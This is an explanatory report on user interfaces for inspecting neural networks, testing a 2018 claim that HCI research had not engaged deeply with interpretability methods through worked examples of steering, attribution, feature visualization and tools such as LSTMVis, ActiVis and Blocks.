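# User interfaces for inspecting neural networks, and how far human-computer interaction research has used interpretability methods

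## The 2018 claim and the concepts needed to test it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of the network can read those numbers, but hardly anyone can tell from them why the network labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever" or finished a sentence with "Paris". Interpretability, a branch of machine learning, develops methods for explaining what happens inside a network. Human-computer interaction (HCI), which here includes research on data visualization, designs and tests the screens and controls through which people could use such explanations.

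*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, March 2018), published in the online machine-learning journal Distill, argued that machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods but studied each one on its own and neglected the interfaces around them. It said HCI researchers had begun to build rich interfaces but had "not yet engaged deeply with these abstractions", and had mostly used them in standard ways where they had used them at all. These abstractions were feature visualization, which generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network; attribution, which estimates how much one part contributed to another; and dimensionality reduction, which turns long lists of numbers into a map that people can look at.

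Whether that judgement was right in 2018, and whether it still holds in late 2026, depends partly on evidence and partly on what "engaged deeply" means.

### What the claim rested on

The 2018 paper cites three systems for the HCI half of its claim. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for tracing the internal states of networks that process text. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents one that let Facebook engineers compare neuron activity across groups of examples. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Bilal and colleagues) examines how image classifiers group similar categories. All three appeared in the same issue of a visualization journal. The 2018 paper later cites three papers from CHI, the main HCI conference, but only to support a different point, that existing tools for comparing models mostly compared their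 outputs.

That sample is small. Kahng and colleagues' survey of related work covers several other interactive tools of the time, including CNNVis, ReVACNN, the Embedding Projector and TensorFlow Playground, none of which is in the 2018 reference list. Adding them might not have changed the verdict. ReVACNN and the Embedding Projector both plot high-dimensional data as a map, which is the standard use of dimensionality reduction that the authors had complained about. The most important omission is CNNVis, which Strobelt and colleagues describe as showing learned features as well as neurons and their connections, because that is closer to feature visualization.

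The 2018 paper also allows for "a few exceptions" and cites three: a 2015 essay by Olah, a 2015 paper by Yosinski and colleagues on visualizing networks, and Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). Two of the three were earlier work by members of the 2018 team, Olah and Carter.

One of the two people who wrote the text, Arvind Satyanarayan, came from HCI. He was a visiting researcher at Google Brain at the time, and MIT CSAIL's *Our Publications* lists papers of his at CHI in both 2018 and 2019. The article's note on contributions credits him and Olah with relating the work to both the machine-learning and HCI communities. The two did not survey HCI papers, report what share used interpretability methods, or define the point at which use becomes deep. Their claim should therefore be treated as the informed opinion of people who knew both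 literatures.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The units that do the combining are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation.

Networks for images run each detector at every position in the picture, and researchers call such a detector a channel. Olah and colleagues therefore describe a layer's activations as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the channel. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels would hold 98,000 activations for a single photograph. A slice of the cube for one channel shows where in the picture that detector responded. The 500 numbers at a single position form an activation vector, also known as a hidden state.

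The same idea applies to language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for every token at every layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a token's sequence of vectors, one per layer, as the model's running state for that token.

People can easily understand a neural network's inputs and outputs. An image classifier, for example, takes in the red, green and blue values of pixels and outputs the probabilities of named categories. Olah and colleagues thought this was why so much interpretability research had dealt with inputs and outputs. The values in between have no such labels. In a blog post that accompanied the article, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) noted that learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even experts. Learning that "the floppy ear detector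 fired" would help, but someone first has to find out that neuron 538 detects floppy ears.

### Directions and steering

Often no single neuron represents a property on its own. Olah and colleagues found neurons that responded to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A more flexible unit is a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across many neurons. In the best-known example, which uses vectors that represent words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that has since found directions in language models for refusal, sentiment, truth and political beliefs, among others. A feature is a property that a network represents through a neuron or a direction.

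The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, so that two numbers describe its state. Over a batch of cheerful sentences the state averages (1, 4), and over neutral sentences (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (−1, 2), a candidate direction for cheerfulness. A new sentence puts the layer in the state h = (3, 1). To make the output more cheerful, one adds some amount of v to h before the next layer runs:

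h′ = h + αv

With the strength α set to 0.5, h′ = (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (2.5, 2). With α set to 2, h′ would be (1, 5). Changing the state in this way is called steering. The later layers compute from the altered state, and the network's weights stay the same. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) includes unchanged weights in its definition of steering. Vectors in real models contain thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same.

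The same direction can also be used to read how cheerful a state is. The score is the sum of each number in h multiplied by the matching number in v. The original state scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 for cheerfulness, and the steered state with α at 0.5 scores 1.5. An interface designer could therefore use the same vector for a gauge that shows cheerfulness or a slider that changes it.

Carter and Nielsen had already built the slider for fonts in 2017. Their network described each letter shape with 40 numbers instead of the image's 4,096 pixels. A user dragged five to ten serif fonts into one box and five to ten sans-serif fonts into another. The tool averaged the 40 numbers for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference as a control. They made a "bolding vector" the same way. Adding a little of it to any font's description thickened the strokes and also lowered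 the crossbar of a capital A to keep the enclosed space open, as professional designers do. The network had learned to do this from its training fonts.

Carter and Nielsen also described how the technique can go wrong. In some face-generating models, adding a "smile" direction made faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. The name given to a direction is therefore a guess about what it does. Carter and Nielsen doubted that the technique would last, but it has. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists the difference of averages among the standard ways to build a steering vector for a language model.

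### Observing a state and intervening on it

Adding αv changes the model's behavior, whereas computing a cheerfulness score does not. The two operations yield different kinds of evidence, and much of the argument about interpretability interfaces depends on this difference.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If the researcher changes the activations and the refusal rate moves, that is stronger evidence, which shows that intervening at that layer alters refusal under the conditions tested. It still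 doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new prompts written to get round it. Showing that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered requires even stronger evidence.

Activation patching is a common intervention that does not require a direction. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation vector at one layer and one token replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that vector contained enough information to change the answer, at least for this pair of prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

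Being able to read a property off a model's internal state does not mean that the same state will reproduce the property elsewhere. An experiment by Ye and colleagues gives some idea of how large the difference can be. They kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the text from which they collected activations. One source was a set of answers that plainly showed the desired behaviour, such as answers full of emoji. Another was prompts that asked for the behaviour, which they read at the last token, before the model had written anything. Although the finished answers displayed the behaviour most openly, vectors averaged over them steered successfully only 19.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for vectors from the end of the prompt. Both figures are averages over three models and four kinds of task, using the best layer and strength found for each method, so they measure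 potential more than everyday reliability.

An interface that only displays activations therefore cannot reveal some distinctions, however good its charts are. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look, weigh and feel the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Users seem to notice this limitation. When Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a display-only technique, one student called it "only a partial view", and several described, without prompting, a tool that would let them check whether the model used what they were seeing.

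### Explanations that never look inside

Much HCI research on explaining AI does not involve hidden layers, and counting it for or against the 2018 claim without saying so would be a mistake. Two of the most familiar methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple model to the pattern. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the parts of the input, so it might show how much income and age each contributed to a loan decision. Both methods use only inputs and outputs, as Huang and colleagues point out, unlike mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to describe the internal computation.

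The distinction is not always clear. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a classification, often relies on calculations that pass through every layer, but the user sees only the input picture with some regions lit up. Olah and colleagues count saliency maps among their examples of "impoverished interfaces", partly because a single pixel means so little and partly because the maps show one category at a time. Huang and colleagues add that the two research communities share many techniques, including saliency maps. The deciding factor is therefore what a paper's interface shows the user, not how the paper is labelled.

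### What makes a method an abstraction

Olah and colleagues used "abstraction" in a demanding sense. They wrote that many interpretability techniques had not yet become abstractions because nothing had pushed their makers to make them "generalizable or composable". A method generalizes if it works beyond the case it was invented for. Attribution usually ran from an output category back to the input pixels, but it can run between any two layers. A method composes if its results can feed into another method. Feature visualization can show that neuron 538 detects floppy ears, and attribution can show how much that neuron raised the score for "Labrador retriever". A user needs both to learn how much the floppy ears contributed to the score.

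The interface side of the claim comes from the 2018 paper's first reference, Michael Nielsen's 2016 essay *Thought as a Technology*, published on his site Cognitive Medium. The essay urges designers to "reify" deep principles, which means turning them into on-screen objects that people can manipulate. For example, textbooks write the conservation of energy as an equation, ½mv² + U(x) = constant. Nielsen's prototype draws it as a surface on which the user watches a particle move, so that learning to use the program means learning the physics. His counterexample is Microsoft Word, which people can master without becoming passable writers. By that standard, an HCI team that runs an existing attribution method and displays the result as a heatmap has used the method without engaging with it deeply.

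### Four questions for an interface

The 2018 article contains no test that one could apply to a tool. The following four questions, written for this report, serve as one. Olah's team neither proposed nor endorsed them.

1. Which internal unit does the interface show? It might be a neuron, a channel, a whole activation vector, a direction, a circuit (a set of connected parts that together carry out some behaviour), or nothing internal at all.
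2. How does anyone know what that unit means? A designer may leave the user to guess from examples, generate a picture of what activates the unit, or attach a label that a person or another model wrote.
3. Does the interface combine methods, so that one result feeds the next, or does it show each in a separate panel?
4. Can the user test a reading by intervening, and see the output change or fail to change?

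The font tool illustrates the scoring. Its unit is a direction in a 40-dimensional space. The direction gets its meaning from the fonts the user chose as examples, with no independent check that it represents only weight or serifs. The tool uses one method and doesn't combine it with attribution or feature visualization. It is designed for intervening, so it does better on the last question than a tool that only displays activations.

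The published scheme closest to these four questions is by Huang and colleagues, who sort interfaces along four dimensions: how the user engages with the internals (inspect, steer or edit), which internals the interface gives access to, what those internals stand for, and what purpose the interaction serves. The first dimension corresponds closely to the last question in the list, and the second to the first question. Their scheme covers what a unit stands for, whereas one of the four questions is how anyone established that. It also has no separate dimension for combining methods, which was the main complaint in 2018. However, it does include purpose, which the four questions leave out. This omission matters because someone contesting a refused loan may be better served by a plain account of which inputs mattered than by a way to inspect the hidden layers, so a tool can score low on all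 four questions and still be the right one for its users.

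## Interfaces that display activations directly

Most of the early tools started from the same kind of table, made by running a network on a set of examples and recording each neuron's activation, with one row per example and one column per neuron. A single row means little on its own, but Kahng and colleagues noted that patterns can emerge when people compare several. Facebook's training sets often had billions of rows, so a tool also had to help people decide which rows to compare. The main designs let users choose rows by phrase, group of examples or category.

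### Searching by phrase

Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis for recurrent networks, which were then widely used for text. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and combines each word with its previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state. LSTMVis plots the activation of each hidden-state unit as a line above the text. An early prototype used a coloured grid, but the grid drew attention to which units were adjacent, and the order of the units is arbitrary.

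In LSTMVis, the user drags across a phrase and sets an activation threshold. The tool keeps the units that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase, and the user can also require them to be below it on the word before or after. It then searches the rest of the dataset for stretches of text where the same units stay above the threshold. It ranks the stretches by how many of the selected units they share, breaks ties in favour of those with fewer additional active units, and returns the top 50. The user can colour the results by part of speech or any other annotation.

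Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match was a noun phrase, though the matches began with different words. Selecting a stretch that began "has invited" returned verb phrases. This suggests that the network had learned to tell the two kinds of phrase apart without being taught grammar. The researchers wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, and they checked it separately by computing the set of active units for every labelled noun and verb phrase in part of the corpus. When they plotted these sets on a two-dimensional map, the two kinds of phrase separated.

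### Which units track an open bracket?

Strobelt and colleagues also tested LSTMVis on an artificial language simple enough for them to know what the network needed to learn. The language consisted of brackets, nested at most four deep, and digits that each equaled the number of brackets open at that point, as in 0(1(2)1)0. They trained a network to predict the next symbol and then looked for units that tracked the depth of nesting.

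Suppose the network had only three units, with these invented values over a short stretch of text:

| Unit | 3 | ( | 4 | 4 | ) | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The user selects the opening bracket and the first 4, with the threshold at 0.5. This rules out unit C, which responds to the bracket and then switches off, and leaves A and B. If the user also requires the unit to be off just before the bracket, this rules out B, which was already on at level three. The remaining unit, A, looks like a detector for the fourth level. In the real network, which had two layers of 300 units, several units fitted the pattern, and the search returned level-four stretches of various lengths.

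These units could be labelled "four brackets open", "no further bracket may open" or "4 is the only digit allowed". In this language the three conditions always occur together, so every match fits all three labels equally well. A unit that means "don't open another bracket" would clearly help a network trained to predict the next symbol. One could feed the network an illegal string with a fifth open bracket and see whether the units switch off, although its behaviour on input unlike anything in training might be hard to interpret.

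Another weakness of the list of matches is that it includes only the stretches where the selected units are most active. It can show that the text is usually at level four when the units are on, but not how often the text is at level four while they are off. The user may spot a few such cases near the original selection, but would have to check every level-four stretch in the data to count them properly.

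A unit that tracks nesting depth perfectly might still have no effect on the prediction. An experimenter could test this by keeping the input at level four, setting the units to their level-three values, and checking whether the network starts to predict another opening bracket. LSTMVis cannot do this because it displays hidden states that were computed earlier and saved to a file.

Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in networks trained on text and biological data rarely had a readable meaning. The main exceptions were units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where they found single units that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

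### Comparing groups and categories

ActiVis, the Facebook tool, has users compare activations instead of searching. The user first picks a layer from a diagram of the whole model. A grid then shows the layer's activations, where each column is a neuron and each row is either a single example or the average over a group the user has defined, such as all questions containing the word "where". Sorting the columns by their activity for one group makes it easier to see which other rows resemble it. Beside the grid, a map places examples with similar activations close together, and a third panel lists which examples the model classified correctly.

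Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts questions into six types. The model mistook many questions about numbers for requests for a description, and many of these began with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" An imagined user, Susan, groups all the questions that start that way and finds no clear pattern in the group's activations. She concludes that the model may not have learned to distinguish the different uses of "What is", and trains new versions that take longer runs of words into account.

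Averages can mislead, because a neuron that is fully on for half a group and off for the other half has the same average as one that is half on for the whole group. Some of the Facebook researchers warned that summary statistics could hide such patterns, and the team added the map partly in response.

The third design organizes activations by category. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017; listed earlier under Bilal, the first author's given name) describes a tool called Blocks. The researchers started with the errors of image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories. They arranged these errors in a confusion matrix, a grid that counts how often a model mistakes each category for each other one. When they put similar categories next to each other, more than 98 per cent of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural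 objects and one for artefacts. Smaller blocks appeared inside these, for groups such as birds.

Blocks uses the same ordering to display a layer's neurons. The user clicks on a group, say wheeled vehicles, and the tool sorts the neurons by how well they single it out:

R = (lower quartile of responses inside the group) ÷ (upper quartile of responses outside it)

If three quarters of the vehicle images produce a response of at least 6, and three quarters of all other images produce at most 2, then R is 3. In an early layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, no neuron picked out wheeled vehicles. In a later layer several did, but some of those also responded strongly to mammals. Alsallakh and colleagues concluded that these neurons detect a pose that the two groups share, rather than vehicles.

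Clicking on a neuron shows the images that activate it most and saliency maps of the regions it responds to. For strawberries, the four most relevant neurons seemed to detect red things, dotted things, things with bumps, and roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries did not activate the "red" neuron, and GoogLeNet often misclassified these images. Converting the whole test set to greyscale reduced performance on fruit by 60 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for wheeled vehicles. This shows that the network relies on colour to recognize fruit, but not that the "red" neuron is responsible.

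Blocks is a partial exception to the 2018 claim that HCI researchers had used interpretability methods mostly in standard ways. Its saliency maps explain a hidden neuron rather than the final category, and users reach them through a ranking of neurons. This is a modest version of what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called for, which was combining interpretability methods.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

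CNNVis, presented by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, handles the large number of neurons by computing each neuron's average activation for every category and clustering neurons with similar averages. The tool draws each cluster as a box of small pictures, one per neuron, and bundles the connections between boxes so that the strongest ones stand out. The pictures are patches of real images that strongly activated the neuron, so CNNVis is further from feature visualization than Liu and colleagues' term for them, "learned features", suggests.

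The Deep Visualization Toolbox, one of the exceptions named in 2018, generated synthetic images as well as displaying activations. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the tool, which connected a classifier to a webcam and displayed its activations live. One layer, for instance, appeared as 256 small greyscale images, one per channel. For a selected channel, the tool also showed the nine training images that activated it most and several synthetic ones. The software made each synthetic image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the channel's activation, using steps such as blurring to keep the result recognizable.

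The researchers moved around in front of the camera and found a channel that responded to faces, although none of the network's 1,000 categories was for faces. Another channel's top nine images suggested that it detected dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in a live picture. There was a partial hint of this in the synthetic images but none in the top nine. Showing only the images that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore make it look more selective than it is.

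Yosinski and colleagues reported what they found using the toolbox themselves, but did not test it with other users. They also presented it at a machine-learning workshop, so the toolbox is weak evidence that HCI researchers had taken up feature visualization.

### Tools for teaching

Some interfaces display activations to explain how neural networks work in general. The best known is TensorFlow Playground (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*), which was designed for people who don't program. The user chooses the number of layers and neurons, the learning rate and one of four artificial datasets, then presses play and watches a small network learn to separate two groups of points.

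Each neuron in the Playground contains a small heat map of its response to every possible input, so the user can see what the neuron has learned. This works because the input is only two numbers, which serve as the axes of the heat map. The images in Yosinski and colleagues' network were 227 pixels on each side with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers, which is far too many dimensions to draw as a heat map.

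CNN Explainer uses real photographs and a trained image classifier. In *CNN EXPLAINER*, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) surveyed 19 people who had studied such networks, and many said the calculations inside the layers were the hardest part to learn. The tool therefore lets a student click on a neuron, watch a small grid of weights slide across the previous layer's output, and open the formula with the actual numbers filled in. Starting from a photograph of a coffee cup, the student can follow the arithmetic towards the answer "espresso". These views explain how a neuron got its value but not what it detects, so a student could understand every multiplication without learning why the network recognizes a cup.

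Wang and colleagues observed 16 students using CNN Explainer, a teaching tool, and reported that it helped them understand how convolutional neural networks work and that they enjoyed using it. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a tool that animates how weights change during training. In a comparison with six established tools, 31 participants gave it the highest usability score. Over 70 per cent said it had substantially increased their sense that training was transparent, though this does not show that they could predict what a network would do.

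### The four questions and the case for these designs

The research tools all show something internal to the network, so they do fairly well on the first of the four questions from the previous section. They differ more in how they give meaning to what they show and in what the user can change.

| Tool | Internal unit | Where its meaning comes from | How the views connect | What the user can vary |
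|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | Hidden units over time | Matching passages and annotations | Selected units drive a search | Phrase and threshold |
| ActiVis | Neurons | Groups the user defines | Linked grid, map and example list | Groups and examples |
| Blocks | Neurons | Category labels, top images, saliency maps | Ranking leads to images and saliency maps | Input images, such as greyscale versions |
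| CNNVis | Clusters of neurons and their connections | Image patches and averages by category | Switchable views of a cluster | Membership of clusters |
| Deep Visualization Toolbox | Channels | Synthetic images, top images, live response | Side by side for one channel | Input, live |

None of the five interfaces lets a user change a hidden activation and see whether the output changes. By the standard of the fourth question, they all help users form hypotheses but not test them.

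The best argument for these designs is that their users often needed to know why a model was performing badly rather than what a neuron meant, and some faults are visible in the raw activations. An expert working with Liu and colleagues had changed two components of an image classifier, after which its training got stuck. He had spent a long time printing out debugging information and had given up. In CNNVis he saw that the weights had almost stopped changing outside the top two layers and that most of them were negative. He also saw that clusters of neurons had zero activation for every category, and that the proportion of such neurons grew from layer to layer.

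This suggested why the network was failing to train. Neurons of this type output zero whenever their total input is negative. Each layer was receiving only zeros and positive numbers and multiplying most of them by negative weights, so its neurons also output zero, and the training method does not update the weights of a neuron that outputs zero. The expert added batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer. The network then trained successfully and reached an error rate of 9.43 per cent, compared with 11.33 per cent for the original design. The tool had helped him work out where to look for the problem, but the improvement doesn't prove every detail of the explanation, because batch normalization helps many networks to train.

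A data scientist at Facebook using ActiVis noticed that some neurons never activated and that very different texts produced oddly similar patterns, and she decided to change the training settings. A genomics researcher using LSTMVis discovered that one layer of his network used very few of its units. With Blocks, Alsallakh and colleagues found overlapping or ambiguous definitions in about 5 per cent of the 1,000 image categories, including separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses". They also noticed that early layers learn to separate broad groups of categories first, and retrained AlexNet, an older classifier, with extra outputs that rewarded it for doing so. Its top five guesses then missed the right answer for 13.02 per cent of images, down from 19.6 per cent. They did not report a version that used arbitrary groups for the extra outputs, so it's unclear how much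 of the gain came from the hierarchy.

These successes are weak evidence about the interfaces. Liu and colleagues designed CNNVis with six experts over twelve months, but three of the six were co-authors. Kahng and colleagues consulted more than 15 Facebook staff and deployed ActiVis on the company's machine-learning platform, which is a real sign of demand, but their case studies were one-hour sessions with three people. Alsallakh and colleagues quote one outside expert, who had built such visualizations himself. Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online and counted about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only around 10 per cent of users tried the demo, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. Over 95 people copied the code to adapt it, which is probably better evidence of its usefulness. None of the four teams compared people using the tool with people using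 only their usual methods, so nobody knows how many of these faults an engineer would have found with a few ordinary plots.

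## Combining feature visualization, attribution and grouping in one interface

Each column in ActiVis or line in LSTMVis represents one neuron, and the user has to work out what that neuron responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same kind of recorded activations but labels each neuron with a picture instead of a number. With these labels, an interface can show how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer and merge hundreds of neurons into a few groups.

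Olah and colleagues demonstrated this on GoogLeNet (called InceptionV1 in many later papers), a classifier that Alsallakh and colleagues had also studied. Olah and colleagues chose it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they didn't know why. Their examples therefore come from a network that suits the method.

### Ways to cut the cube

The layer described earlier has 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels. Single cells show exactly which detector fired and where, but there are 98,000 of them. Cutting the cube by position leaves 196 vectors, each covering everything the layer detected at one spot, which may mix an ear, fur and background. Cutting it by channel separates the ear from the fur, but a list with one total per channel no longer shows where in the photograph the ear was.

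Olah and colleagues treated how to divide a network's activations as an interface decision, because every option either hides something or gives the user too much to read.

### Generating a picture of what a unit detects

Training a network adjusts its weights to fit a set of images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image instead. It usually starts from random noise and repeats one small step, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes in this form:

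x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, a is the activation of the chosen unit, and η sets the step size. The gradient, ∂a/∂x, is how fast a changes as each pixel gets brighter.

Suppose an image had only two pixels and the unit computed a = 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second increases the activation. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with a step size η of 0.1, one step gives (0.7, 0.4), and the activation rises from 0.5 to 1.0. In a real network the gradient changes from step to step, and the software repeats this step until a pattern emerges.

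Searching the dataset for photographs that activate the unit would be easier than generating an image, but photographs contain many things at once. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a neuron whose top photographs all showed dogs' heads. It might have been detecting heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The generated image had a snout, eyes and fur arranged as they are on a head, which suggested that the neuron was detecting heads.

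Without further constraints, the method produces what *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes as a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A third is to use a separate generative model to restrict the search to realistic images. This gives the most convincing pictures, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the generative model.

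Even a clear image may show only part of what a unit responds to. The image generated for one GoogLeNet unit looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detected fur texture. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this.

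### The semantic dictionary

A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a visualization of its unit and sorts the pairs by activation size. For a photograph of a dog, it might show a floppy ear, then a snout, then fur, whereas a tool like ActiVis would show three numbered columns. Users can apply it to every position in the photograph to see what the layer detected across the scene. They can also repeat this for several layers to follow the change from edges to textures to parts of animals.

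Olah and colleagues preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the ear's length, droop and surroundings. Other units may detect things that have no short name, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water. In his later talk, Olah compared the pictures to variable names in a program, because a picture is easier to remember than a label like "4b:409".

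People still name the pictures when they discuss them, as the team did with "floppy ear", but the dictionary lets others look at the picture and disagree with the name.

### Attribution between any two layers

The dictionary shows which detectors fired, but a detector can fire strongly and have little effect on the answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a unit's effect by linear approximation:

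attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient here is the rate at which the score for a category, such as "Labrador retriever", rises as the unit's activation rises. Take two channels with invented values:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution to "Labrador retriever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Floppy ear | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Sorting the list by attribution instead of activation puts the floppy ear first instead of fur. This makes sense if many of the categories the network is choosing between have fur and few have floppy ears. The attribution for a whole position is the sum of the products for all its channels.

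The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate. Suppose the Labrador score rises with the fur activation until the activation reaches 2.0, then stays flat. At 3.0 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though removing the fur would lower the score.

The same formula can estimate how much an edge detector contributed to the floppy-ear detector, using the floppy-ear detector's activation in place of the category's score. In one of the team's interfaces, a user clicks on a channel to see which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which channels in higher layers it supports most. In another, pointing at a position in one hidden layer highlights the related positions in other layers.

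Olah and colleagues argued that interface design had improved a method here. Attribution between hidden layers was already possible in principle, but they thought nobody would have known what the results meant without pictures to label them. Their argument is a persuasive account of how their own work developed. It is also the main reason to care about the 2018 complaint, because if it holds more generally, a lack of HCI involvement slows the development of methods as well as interfaces.

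### Keeping the display small

Hundreds of pictures are still too many to read. The team used matrix factorization, which approximates a large table by combining a few simple patterns. They flattened the cube into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looked for channels that tended to fire at the same positions.

Here is a table small enough to factorize by eye, with four positions and three channels:

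| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At the first two positions, the ear channel is twice as active as the fur channel, so one group with the pattern (2, 1, 0) can describe both positions. Its weights over the four positions are (2, 1, 0, 0), because the activations at position 1 are twice the pattern and those at position 2 are equal to it. A second group has the pattern (0, 0, 3) and the weights (0, 0, 1, 2). Multiplying each pattern by its weights and adding the results reproduces the table exactly.

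Two groups need 14 numbers to describe a table of 12, so grouping saves nothing at this size. With 196 positions and 500 channels, however, six groups would need 4,176 numbers instead of 98,000. The interface can also show each group simply, as one picture generated from its pattern and a map of its weights over the photograph.

Real activations rarely fit this exactly. If the ear and fur channels had equal values at a fifth position, the group's fixed two-to-one ratio would be wrong there, and the algorithm would search for the patterns with the smallest total error.

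Olah and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the patterns or the weights, so one group can't cancel out part of another. This constraint makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the data, but in the team's experience it also made them more independent and easier to interpret.

A designer also has to choose which table to factorize. Groups from the activations show what the layer detected, groups from the gradients show what would change the network's behaviour, and groups from the attributions show what caused its current answer. In the example above, the fur channel would probably count for less in a table of attributions than in a table of activations.

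The algorithm computes the groups separately for each photograph, so a user who opens a second photograph has to learn a new set. The team also tried to make the groups in one layer combine naturally into the groups in the next, but said they were not confident in their method.

### The grammar and the Labrador example

Olah and colleagues proposed a grammar for describing such interfaces. An interface consists of elements, and each element shows content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as generated pictures or a chart. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into atoms, which can be neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer.

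Their opening example uses a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The user wants to know why the network gave a high score to "Labrador retriever" and how the evidence for that label compares with the evidence for "tiger cat". In the grammar, the interface comes out like this:

| Step | Layer and atoms | Content | Presentation | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channels of a middle layer, mixed4d | Activations | Generated pictures | None |
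| 2 | The same channels and the output categories | Attributions to the two labels | Evidence scores | Keep the channels that matter to either label |
| 3 | The individual neurons of one channel | Activations | Heat map over the photograph | Show when the user points at a channel |

The first step shows the user a vocabulary of parts. The second keeps only the parts that support one label or the other, such as the floppy ear for the Labrador. The third shows whether the floppy-ear channel responded to the puppy's ear or to something else in the photograph. A saliency map could have highlighted the ear, but the user would have had to guess whether its shape, colour or edge mattered.

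This interface does much better than the earlier tools on the third of the four questions, whether one method's results feed into the next, but no better on the fourth. An attribution of 0.9 for the floppy-ear channel in effect means that switching the channel off would lower the Labrador score by about 0.9, but the user can't switch it off in the interface to check.

The grammar can also describe older designs. In its terms, LSTMVis displays the activations of one layer in a line chart, with hidden units as the atoms, and filters them by a threshold. Describing a tool this way makes it easier to see which parts a designer could swap. The grammar doesn't show which of the many possible combinations would help anyone. The article reports no user study, and the team called their interfaces "speculative".

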